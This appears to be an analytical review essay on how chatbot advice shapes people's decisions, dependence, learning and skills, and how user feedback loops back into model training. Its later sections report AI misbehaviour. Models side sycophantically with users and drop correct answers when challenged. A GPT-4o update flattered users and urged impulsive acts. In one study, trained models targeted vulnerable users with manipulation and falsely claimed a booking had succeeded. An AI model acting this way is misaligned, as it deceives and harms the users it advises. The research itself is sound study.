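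The advice helps to explain the result, because people can follow advice that matches what they already intended without changing what they do. When the advisers named a sum, the chatbot and the humans both suggested about £36 on average. Yet when the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the prize, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation it seems to have adapted to the person it was talking to, and it affirmed their plans in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers.

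The result also differs from that of the fundraising experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 outdid professional canvassers. In that experiment, the researchers told the model to raise money, whereas Maier and colleagues told it only that someone would ask for advice.

### Part of the way to the recommendation

People can also follow advice to varying degrees. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products. All of them bore the investment risk in their own workplace pensions. After choosing, they saw an AI's recommended portfolio beside their own and could revise their choice. They could earn a bonus of up to 30,000 won, or about $20, based on a simulation of their final portfolio's performance.

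Participants saw one of two recommendations, chosen at random. The aggressive one, from GPT-4 Turbo, had 60% of the money in high-risk products, and the cautious one, from GPT-4o, had 20%. If everyone had copied the recommendation they saw, the two groups' high-risk allocations would have differed by 40 percentage points. They differed by about 14, so roughly a third of the gap between the recommendations carried over into people's choices. Across the whole portfolio, 37% of the gap carried over.

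Among the 81% of participants who revised their portfolios, the average person made about half of the recommended change. The average distance between a participant's portfolio and the recommendation fell by only 21%, but this understates how far people followed the advice, because many also made unrelated changes. Similarly, a walker who starts ten kilometres south of a village and goes five kilometres north and five east has covered half of the northward distance. She is still about seven kilometres from the village, which is only 29% closer. Choi and colleagues call the influence "substantial but incomplete", which seems fair.

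The advice changed how much risk people took but didn't detectably improve the return they could expect for that risk. How risky someone's pension ended up therefore depended partly on which model had made the recommendation, and participants didn't know which model that was.

### Why the experiments give different answers

Much of the disagreement between studies about how far people follow a chatbot's advice comes from how the researchers measured following. People appeared to follow it readily in Britain, about a third of the way in South Korea and not at all when giving to charity. In the pension experiment, 81% of participants revised their portfolios and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation, which is about 77% of all participants. If Choi and colleagues had asked people whether they had followed the advice, they might have got a figure very close to the British 75.6%, because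 a yes-or-no question counts a small adjustment the same as following the advice completely.

People's prior opinions probably matter too. The pension participants had already committed to a portfolio, and earlier research on advice found that people give too much weight to their own first judgement. More than a quarter of the participants believed that their original portfolio offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, which was true for only 3%. These overconfident participants moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for the others. In the donation experiment, the sum people first had in mind strongly predicted how much they gave. By contrast, most of the Chinese patients who wrote to the chatbot wanted to know what was wrong with them, so they may not have had a firm opinion beforehand.

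Those patients had also chosen to consult it. The pension participants received a recommendation whether they wanted one or not, and the British participants were paid to have a conversation, though they chose the subject. People who seek advice may be more willing to act on it. But the hospital figure for users can't be compared directly with the others, because it measures a change in what physicians ordered rather than how closely patients followed a recommendation.

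The size of the stakes is a less convincing explanation. The estimated effect on users was large at the hospital, where the visits were real, even though people might be expected to be more cautious there than in a hypothetical pension decision. People may also find it hard to learn when caution is needed. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people could judge an AI assistant's reliability over several conversations only if they found out the right answers. A patient who skips an antibiotic and recovers, for example, doesn't find out whether it would have helped.

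Evidence is mixed on whether people respond to the quality of an adviser's reasons. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people were less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice when it came with a poor justification. But adding a short explanation to the pension recommendation had no clear effect. Bad reasons may influence people's response to advice more than good ones do.

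### Caution written far from the clinic

The chatbot in Sichuan warned about drugs and recommended tests. Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to how developers protect themselves and their users. A developer may be sued if its model recommends a drug that harms someone, whereas the patient and the health system bear the cost of an unnecessary scan. OpenAI's published guidelines at the time listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among the aims of its models' behaviour.

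Another explanation is that the chatbot was giving sensible advice. It couldn't examine anyone, and a careful doctor in that position would also hesitate to recommend antibiotics and might suggest a test. To check whether the pattern was limited to one product, Chen and colleagues sent the patients' opening messages to six widely used models. All six recommended tests freely, but the share of drug mentions without a warning or reservation ranged from 10% to 56%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the strength of the caution reflects design choices rather than the medical evidence, which is the same for every developer.

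The models differ in how cautiously they treat drugs, so they can't all have the level of caution right, but the comparison doesn't show that fear of lawsuits explains the difference. GPT-4o looked unusually incautious partly because it often wrote that "the doctor may prescribe" something, which the researchers' method counted as an unqualified recommendation. Differences in training data or phrasing could produce much of the remaining variation.

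The hospital experiment also did not test whether a less cautious chatbot would have led to more prescriptions, because every patient with the link got the same chatbot. The pension experiment partly fills this gap, because it varied the advice and people's choices varied with it. Together, the two experiments make it likely that making a medical chatbot more or less cautious would change what physicians order.

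Prescribing across the hospital in Sichuan can fall without anyone having wanted it to, even when everyone involved acts reasonably and for their own purposes. Someone who writes a rule against recommending particular drugs may be thinking only about a user who takes the wrong pill, or about the company's legal risk. The patient wants to know what is causing the pain, and the physician responds to the patient.

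The hospital sees about 900 outpatients a day, and roughly two-thirds of them book online. If it offered the chatbot to everyone who books online and the effect stayed the same, about 28 fewer visits a day would include a prescription and about 16 more would include a test. Removing the chatbot's warnings wouldn't let a developer avoid this kind of influence, because a chatbot that recommended drugs more freely would probably change prescriptions too. Now that Chen and colleagues have measured the effect, developers can no longer say that it was unforeseeable.

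## Repeated use, dependence and loss of skill

Most of the Sichuan patients who tried the chatbot sent it a single message. People who talk to one every day may change in ways that wouldn't show after one message. Suppose Nora, who knows nobody in Bristol, chats with hers every evening and feels low when the service is down. She also asks it how to answer each message from her new manager. At work it writes her spreadsheet formulas, so she never learns to write them herself.

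People use the word "dependence" for three separate problems: emotional attachment, handing over decisions, and failing to keep or gain a skill. Nora could lose interest in the evening chats and still be unable to write a formula. Researchers measure attachment with questionnaires, search transcripts for handed-over decisions, and test skill by taking the chatbot away.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

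To study attachment to chatbots, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of topic. Some people could discuss anything, some received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and some received an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

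Participants filled in questionnaires on four outcomes. Loneliness, scored from 1 to 4, is how isolated people feel. Socialising, scored from 0 to 5, is how much contact they have with family, friends and others. Emotional dependence, scored from 1 to 5, covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and a sense of needing it. Problematic use is excessive or compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life.

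The randomised comparisons produced differences of about a tenth of a point or less. Among people who spent the same time chatting, those who used either voice ended the month less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. Personal topics left people lonelier but less dependent than a free choice of subject did. Most people were near the bottom of the dependence scale, and the average after the first week was 1.45.

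Even these comparisons aren't purely randomised, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for time spent, and the version people received affected how long they talked. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and users of the expressive voice averaged 6.16. Someone who used the plain text version for ten minutes a day may therefore have been keener than someone who used the expressive voice for the same time. If keener people are more prone to dependence, the adjustment would make text look worse than it is.

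More alarmingly, people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on both dependence and problematic use. But the researchers didn't assign how long people talked. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but that doesn't account for things that happened during the month. For example, a participant whose closest friend moved away in the second week might have felt lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more. To find out whether longer use does harm, researchers would have to assign usage time at random.

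The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT makes people more or less lonely than not using it. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did socialising, but holidays or the season could explain both changes. The experiment also provides little evidence about very heavy use, since participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and the most active averaged less than half an hour.

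### Lonely people and AI friends

In November 2026 the polling company Gallup and a research group at Boston Children's Hospital published a survey of 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) reports that a third had used AI as a companion, including half of those who used AI every day. These figures include people who tried this once, so they don't measure dependence.

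After adjustment for other factors, those who had used AI as a companion also had about 70% higher odds of reporting high loneliness, according to Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?*. Odds compare the number of people who report something with the number who don't, so the gap is smaller than it may sound. If 25 in every 100 other young people reported high loneliness, 70% higher odds would mean that about 36 in every 100 companion users did.

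The survey can't show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first, because each person answered only once. Lonely teenagers may turn to chatbots for company, or chatbots may take up evenings that teenagers would otherwise spend with friends. Something else, such as moving to a new town, may make a teenager both lonely and curious about AI companions. Any of these could produce the link despite the adjustment. Gallup's researchers make the same point about direction. They also used non-random online samples in 14 of the 16 countries, so the figure of a third may not hold for young people in general.

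Researchers who follow the same people over time can at least see whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) summarises the answer to whether talking to a chatbot makes people less lonely as "a pretty clear no". Its headline makes the stronger claim that chatbots make people lonelier.

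That headline is too strong. The researchers tracked major life events, which rules out some other explanations, but the participants still chose how much to use a chatbot. A man whose marriage is slowly failing might start talking to one in March and report much more loneliness in September. The failing marriage could explain both, even though the chatbot use came before the increase in loneliness.

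Experiments that assign people to talk to a chatbot have found benefits, at least in the short term. Tappin describes a series of experiments in the *Journal of Consumer Research* that tested OpenAI's models. In one, talking to GPT-3 for fifteen minutes reduced loneliness about as much as talking to an anonymous stranger online, while watching YouTube or sitting alone with one's thoughts did not reduce it. In another, people who talked to GPT-4 every day for a week reported less loneliness on most days than people who didn't.

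Tappin also discusses a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that experts had adapted for mental health treatment. Using it for four weeks reduced participants' serious symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. However, the researchers compared participants with people on a waiting list, and waiting for treatment may itself make people feel worse. Therabot might have shown less benefit if compared with a human therapist or a support group.

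These benefits are compatible with the findings about heavy users. Talking to a chatbot could make someone feel better that evening, but a year of such conversations could take the place of friendships that would have helped more. The loneliness experiments that Tappin describes did not compare talking to a chatbot with spending time with friends or family.

It's also unclear how much attachment should count as dependence. In Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, some American users of AI companions said they would be unhappy to lose access, but people would also be unhappy to lose a dog or a choir. Attachment seems worrying when someone tries to use a companion less and can't, or gives up other relationships for it. Asking about losing access doesn't distinguish these people from those who simply enjoy the conversations.

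### Handing over decisions

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for people who were letting a chatbot run parts of their lives. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, without reading users' messages themselves. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic.

The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or acts against their own values. Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each problem. They rated the potential for acting against one's values as mild if a user asks about a minor decision, such as whether to send a message now. It is moderate if the user regularly hands over significant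 decisions, and severe if the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life.

Under this definition, seeking advice from an authority doesn't by itself disempower anyone. A patient may reasonably defer to a doctor, and isn't disempowered if the result fits the patient's own values. Nora's habit of asking about her manager's messages may likewise be harmless if the replies match what she would want to say.

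Severe cases were rare. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had a severe potential for distorted beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. The severe rates for value judgements and actions were lower, though still above one in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for at least one of these problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

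Some conversations contained signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted false beliefs and often acted on them, for example by ending a relationship or moving house. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values. Many of these users had asked Claude to write messages to a partner, relative or former partner, then sent them and regretted it. "It wasn't me" was a typical comment. These messages were mediated effects, since the users had to send them.

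Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never return to say so. That seems right, but classification errors could also make the measured rates too high. If the classifier wrongly flagged just one in 5,000 ordinary conversations, that alone could account for a rate of 0.018%. The researchers checked the classifier against human ratings and found it within one severity level more than 95% of the time. That is an easy test with only four levels, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation that people hadn't rated severe. The figures are therefore more useful as a rough guide to where problems occur than as a count of them.

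The analysis also can't show people becoming dependent, because it treats each conversation separately. Some users asked Claude whether to shower or eat first, but the transcripts don't show whether they could decide such things a year earlier. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, signs of disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Individuals may have grown more reliant, or different people may have started leaving ratings. As Claude improved, users may also have had fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about, so personal conversations would have made up a larger share of those rated.

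The ratings are a poor measure of harm. Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favorably than average. Ratings were also above average when users had adopted a false belief, since people who have been misled usually don't know it. They were below average when users had acted against their values, presumably because many had come back to complain.

People who talk to a chatbot regularly can keep some control over the exchange. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults chatted for a month with a companion called Day, which had a hidden goal for each conversation. Some felt pushed when Day kept returning to a subject, but participants also set limits, and they always decided when a chat began and ended. When the researchers revealed Day's strategies, some participants felt more in control and others felt like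 puppets. Interviews with 22 people can't show how common these reactions are, but they suggest that a user and a chatbot can influence each other over a month.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Training on people's ratings encourages chatbots to agree with their users, which may make it especially tempting to hand over a judgement to them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how common such agreement is and how it affects people. They gave eleven AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

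The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict taken from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that either took their side or criticised them.

After these live chats, people who had received approving replies from the model considered themselves more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, change their behaviour or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects in the imagined conflicts were larger. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received approving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received critical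 ones. Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that the reply came from a human changed the effects on judgement and willingness to repair the relationship.

A written apology is closer to behaviour than a rating is, but Cheng and colleagues measured everything after a single interaction and didn't find out whether anyone made up with a friend. The evidence for their title's claim that sycophancy "promotes dependence" is also weak. People who had received approval said they were about 13% more likely to return with similar questions, which shows a preference but doesn't establish dependence.

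The experiments also lacked a neutral model. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. So the experiments measured only the difference between the effects of approval and criticism. In the live chats, people rated themselves at about 5.2 out of 7 after approval and 4.2 after criticism. If they would have said 5.2 without talking to anyone, the whole difference came from the criticism.

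Tappin builds a broader objection on this point. The instructions for one of the critical models told it to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and he argues that few people would otherwise have consulted such an adviser. They might have brooded alone, or talked to a husband or close friend, who could be even more willing to take their side. Cheng and colleagues did compare the models with human advice, but that advice came from strangers on the internet and advice columnists. Tappin concludes that chatbots could do harm or good, depending on what people would have done without them. In the loneliness experiments, for example, GPT-3 did better than YouTube but no better than a stranger.

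He is right about whether people are better off having chatbots. But a developer deciding how its chatbot should respond is choosing between a more and a less flattering version of the same product, so comparing those two versions is more useful than comparing the chatbot with a husband. A fairer experiment would replace the model that condemns the user with one that asks what the other person might say. And the likelihood that people would get bad advice elsewhere doesn't justify giving it to them.

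A friend's support may also have less influence than the same words from a chatbot. Nora knows that her aunt is on her side and can take that into account. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the flattering model "objective" or "fair", and approval had a stronger effect on people who saw its source as objective.

Repeated use creates a further problem for Tappin's comparison, because it can change the alternatives to using a chatbot. He mentions that if everyone uses chatbots, the friend you would have called may be busy talking to one. One person's own use can also change her alternatives. If Nora spends a year of evenings with her chatbot and stops calling her friends in Leeds, her alternative on any given night is to be alone in her flat, and the chatbot looks beneficial by comparison. Judging the habit requires comparing her life with the one she would have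 had if she had never started it.

### Learning with the answers at hand

Losing a skill doesn't always matter. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. The loss matters more when people need the skill to check what the machine produces, as programmers do when they review AI-written code.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers learn less when a chatbot helps them. They recruited 52 people who regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a set of tools for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, were allowed to use a GPT-4o-based chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Immediately afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

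The group with the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the other group, according to InfoQ (2026). The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without the assistant had run into more errors while working and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them how. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time, but everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

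Scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. The four people who had it write everything finished fastest but scored 39%. The four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code were the slowest and scored 24%. The seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves scored 65%, about as well as the group without AI. The two who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result scored 86%.

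These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach. Someone who asks about concepts may be more curious and might have learned more with or without an assistant. The experiment shows that access to the assistant reduced learning on average, but not that telling people to ask about concepts would prevent this. A further experiment could test that by assigning the approach at random.

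Shen and Tamkin expect greater losses with AI agents that write code without a conversation, because composing a question takes some thought. Some participants spent several minutes rereading the task before asking anything, which may have helped them learn.

Studies in schools raise the same concern. Bastani and co-authors titled their study of high-school mathematics *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites that study and a randomised trial of knowledge retention whose title describes ChatGPT as a "cognitive crutch".

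In other experiments that Shen and Tamkin review, people wrote better social media posts and performance reviews with AI, and consultants without technical training did better data analysis, but they were no better at these tasks afterwards without it. One group of researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton, which makes its wearer stronger only while it is on. These results show a failure to improve, which is different from a loss of skill. The programmers couldn't have lost their skill with Trio, since they started with none. To detect a loss, researchers would have to test experienced people, have a random half work with an assistant for months, and then test everyone again without it.

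In one of Shen and Tamkin's early trials, 35% of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI did so anyway, and about 25% still did after the researchers issued stricter warnings. This unplanned result suggests that people turn to AI readily. These participants may have needed the help or just wanted to finish a paid task quickly. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to make sure nobody in the comparison group used AI.

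### How long the effects last

Shen and Tamkin tested people within about an hour, and Cheng and colleagues did so after a single interaction. The trials of ChatGPT and Therabot each lasted four weeks. Only the study of companionship followed people for a year, and its participants chose how much to use a chatbot. So there is good evidence that a chatbot can change what people feel, intend or learn in the short term, but much weaker evidence that using one causes lasting changes in behaviour.

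In the persuasion experiments, the effect of one conversation on donations had disappeared after a few months. But someone who talks to a chatbot every evening has the next conversation before the effect of the last one has faded, so small effects can build up. How far they build up depends on how quickly each one fades.

Suppose each evening's chat adds 0.1 points to Nora's reliance on the chatbot, on a scale from 0 to 100, and 5% of the total fades every day. Her reliance levels off when the daily gain equals the daily loss, at 0.1 ÷ 0.05, or 2 points. After four weeks it is about 1.5. Now suppose each chat adds 0.062 points and 1% fades every day. After four weeks her reliance is again about 1.5, but it will eventually reach about 6. A researcher who measured Nora only at the end of a four-week trial couldn't tell these cases apart.

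If Nora stopped using the chatbot, her reliance would halve in about two weeks in the first case and about ten weeks in the second. Tappin points out that social media researchers already run experiments in which people give up their accounts for a while. Researchers could similarly ask a random half of a large group of daily chatbot users to stop for two months, then see whether those users made their own decisions and relearned what they had let the chatbot do. They could also see how those users spent their free evenings. If many of them phoned a friend, the chatbot had probably been taking the friend's place, but if they watched television, it probably hadn't.

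## Whether the consequences return to the system

Many researchers think that acting requires a closed loop, in which a system changes something, perceives the result and adjusts. Someone who lights a stove feels whether the room warms up, and adds wood if it doesn't. Nora moved to Bristol three months after a chatbot recommended it, but the chatbot received no sign of the move unless she went back and mentioned it.

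An agent doesn't have to perceive the result of every action. A man who writes a will has acted, although he won't see anyone carry it out. But he learned what documents and promises do from years of watching people respond to them. So the more plausible requirement is that an agent can usually find out what its actions do, since otherwise it could never tell a good move from a bad one.

Active inference, the theory behind Kulveit and colleagues' argument about actuators, includes this requirement. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) describes an agent that prefers some states to others, predicts how its surroundings will change after each possible act, and picks the act most likely to lead to a preferred state. The agent uses observations to correct its beliefs about its surroundings. Without them, it would soon be planning from outdated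 beliefs.

Murray-Smith and colleagues also treat a person and a computer as each other's surroundings. Nora's messages are the chatbot's sensory input, and the chatbot's replies are part of hers. By that standard, a conversation alone is a closed loop, but that loop doesn't include the flat in Bristol.

### The missing half

In 2023, Kulveit and colleagues argued that language models fitted active inference except that they lacked a tight loop between producing output and perceiving its effects. Developers trained a new base model only about once a year, and most effects of earlier models didn't feed into that training. A model could read a user's answer or search the web, but neither changed the model itself.

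The consequences of a chatbot's output may return to the system by three routes. Text that a model writes may end up on web pages and then in the training data of its successor. A company may also use conversations with users to adjust later versions of the same model, or update the model continuously as users respond. The feedback loop is tighter when the consequences return sooner, when the new model keeps more of the old one's weights, and when the returning data make up more of its training.

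Giovanni Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, who work on active inference, argue in *Generating meaning* that living things understand the world because they intervene in it and so keep testing their beliefs. They think language models lack this ability to intervene, as well as fast feedback. Intervention is valuable because we can't tell from records alone whether consulting a chatbot causes people to move house. But a model can still learn something about causes passively, from reports of experiments that other people ran.

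Pezzulo, Parr and Friston's other reason, in *Shared worlds, shared minds* (2025), is that organisms learn what matters to them by sensing their own internal states, such as hunger or cold. A language model is trained on descriptions of cold, but it never needs to get warm. The article allows that a system without a body could still learn through interaction, as a digital sports coach could by tracking athletes' performance and learning which advice helps. This brings the two sides close together on learning, but they still disagree about whether anything can matter to a system that has no body to keep alive, and a faster feedback loop wouldn't settle that.

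Siddharth Chaturvedi's idea of proxy embodiment treats users as the chatbot's sensors and limbs. In the Donders Institute article, he says that critics expect sensing and acting to happen at the same pace. If we drop that expectation, he argues, the chatbot's embodiment is only "delayed".

Delay seems to be the smallest difficulty. Nora gets feedback from her hand automatically, but the chatbot gets it only when she chooses to provide it, and she may leave out that she regrets the move. Unlike a hand, she can also refuse the chatbot's suggestions. A later model that learns from her story may have no sign that an earlier one was involved.

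### Four ways back

Consequences return to the system most quickly through the user's next message. If Nora writes "I took the job and I'm miserable", the same model receives this along with the earlier conversation. It has only her account of Bristol and nothing to check it against.

Models can also respond badly to what users tell them. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of openly available models, some with only basic training and others with the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. After the model answered a multiple-choice question, the user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The basic versions largely kept their answers. Every version with further training abandoned correct answers more often than the basic model it came from, even among answers the models had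 held equally firmly.

When the user named a different answer, most of the further-trained models gave up answers they were confident in nearly as readily as answers they were unsure of. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance, because a system that treated the objection as evidence would change its answer less readily when it was more confident. The models were fairly small and mostly from 2024, so the rates may not hold for current chatbots. But the results show that the consequence of an answer can reach the system within seconds and still give it little information about whether the answer was right.

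Consequences return more slowly through memory. Some chatbots save notes about a user and add them to later conversations, so something Nora says may return days or months later. If the company has replaced the model by then, the notes go to the new model.

Such notes could help a chatbot learn from how its advice turned out, but they can also make it more agreeable. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users, each written to tempt the model into agreeing when it should object. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. When a long conversation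 about science separated the profile from the message, the profile added only about 4 points. Real memories are messier than these profiles, so the figures measure how sensitive the models are to a profile rather than how often the problem occurs.

Ratings return much less information, often just a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but they can change the model. The version that learns from a rating is usually released weeks or months after the conversation. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so this feedback was already faster in 2025 than the yearly cycle Kulveit and colleagues described for base models.

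Consequences return most slowly through published text. People write about what they did after talking to a chatbot, newspapers report on the crowd that gathered in Dublin for a nonexistent parade, and some of this ends up in the training data of a new model, possibly one from another company. Kulveit and colleagues compare learning from such data to overhearing conversations that jump every few minutes to other speakers and other years. A model trained on the Dublin reports could learn that hundreds of people turned up, but it would learn this the same way it learns any other news.

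### When a prediction changes what it predicts

A model can affect its own future training data without perceiving anything. Researchers study this under the name performative prediction. They write θ for the numbers that define a model and D(θ) for the distribution of data that people produce once that model is in use. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a piece of data z. A developer who keeps retraining chooses, each time, the model with the lowest average loss on the data that the last one led to:

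θ(next) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ(now))

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on D(θ) gives the same θ again.

Suppose a chatbot tells people with job offers what share of people in their position move. Here θ is that one number. Before the chatbot existed, 30% moved, so the developer starts with a forecast of 30%. But the forecast influences people. Suppose the share who move is 20% plus half the forecast. A forecast of 30% then leads 35% to move. After retraining, the chatbot forecasts 35%, and 37.5% move. The next forecast is 37.5%, and 38.75% move. The figures approach 40%, which is stable because 20% plus half of 40% is 40%.

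The forecast is then exactly right, so a developer who checked only its accuracy would find nothing wrong, even though ten more people in every hundred move than before.

The figures settle because a change of one point in the forecast changes behaviour by only half a point, so each round halves the remaining distance. If people did whatever the forecast implied, every forecast would come true and be stable. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives the example of a student who hears that she is unlikely to do well in an exam, studies less and gets a lower grade.

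Retraining can even settle on the worst option available. For example, a chatbot coach might set the difficulty of its users' training plans, from 0 to 1. The benefit is the difficulty times the users' motivation, and the harm from tiredness is half the square of the difficulty. Harder plans excite people, so motivation is 0.8 times the difficulty. At a difficulty of 1, the benefit is 0.8 and the harm is 0.5, so the net benefit is 0.3.

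The developer now sees a motivation of 0.8 in the data and calculates that the best plan for such people has a difficulty of 0.8. But the easier plan lowers their motivation to 0.64, so the next plan has a difficulty of 0.64, and so on towards zero. The net benefit falls from 0.30 to 0.19 to 0.12 and eventually to zero, the lowest value in the range. The developer went wrong by treating motivation as a fact about the users, when the coach had produced it.

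Kulveit and colleagues predict that models in a tighter feedback loop will learn to change the world to match their predictions. Ordinary retraining on text doesn't obviously teach this, because it takes the data as given and doesn't reward replies for changing people. Training rewards a model for influencing people when it links particular replies to what those people did next, as training on users' ratings does.

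### Rewarding what users like

Ratings are free and show what users enjoy, so companies have a reason to train on them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers at Meta trained one model to predict which replies would receive a "Love" reaction and used its predictions, along with measures of helpfulness and safety, to train a chatbot. Love reactions rose by 28% in live tests, so this part of the loop works with real users. But people may love a reply because it agrees with them.

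Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human feedback makes this worse. To a first approximation, the training produces more replies that endorse the user's belief if, among the replies the model would have written before it, those that endorse the belief have a higher average reward than those that don't.

Even a small difference in reward can have a large effect on how often a model agrees. In a common form of this training, if all agreeing replies score higher than the others by the same gap, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(strength × gap), where e is about 2.72 and the strength is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If a model starts out agreeing in 40% of its replies, and agreeing replies score only 0.1 higher, agreement rises to 64% at a strength of 10 and to 83% at a strength of 20.

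It is less clear how much people prefer agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large datasets of people's choices between replies. In the dataset with the strongest preference, people chose the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. In the dataset with the weakest, the difference was only 1.5 percentage points. Much of the preference was for agreeing with true claims. When the user made an unjustified moral claim, voters on a public website clearly favoured the more agreeable replies, but participants in a study designed to capture diverse values slightly disfavoured them.

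Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple account that people teach models to flatter them. That describes the choices fairly, but the arithmetic above suggests that even a weak preference could matter. A model might learn to agree only with true claims, or it might learn that agreement itself is rewarded. Finding out which would require training models on these collections, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues only analysed.

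Researchers have shown that a model can learn inappropriate agreement without any users. They asked one AI model to write marking schemes for values such as supportiveness, then trained a small model on the marks. The scheme for supportiveness penalised replies that "challenge the user's position". Across 20 values picked because they seemed likely to cause this problem, schemes that favoured the value produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than schemes that favoured its opposite. Sycophancy therefore doesn't prove that a model has been learning from its users.

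Learning from users also carries the danger that the model can learn whom to flatter. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, the user was considering whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The user then decided, and the outcome affected the later ratings. The researchers made the harmful choice feel good at first. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more of the simulated users went ahead.

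The chatbot's replies affected what people did, and those actions in turn affected the chatbot, though only in simulation. Replies that led to smoking earned better ratings, so training made such replies more likely. The set-up did not require the chatbot to want people to smoke.

In another setting, only 2% of the users would reward a chatbot for encouraging their worst impulses. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged those impulses, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Paid raters are harder to exploit this way, because a model usually has no information about the individual rater. A user's rating comes with a conversation full of personal detail, and a memory feature would supply more.

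Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem. Mixing in ordinary safety training helped little. Filtering out bad conversations helped in some settings, but not as intended in one where the chatbot booked tickets and the booking system failed. The chatbot trained without the filter learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, while the one trained with it learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

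The experiment used no real people, and the model is now old, so the results can't be used to estimate how many actual users would reward harmful replies. But they make it hard to argue that a problem affecting 2% of users is too rare to influence training.

### GPT-4o and its users

OpenAI soon had a related problem with real users. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

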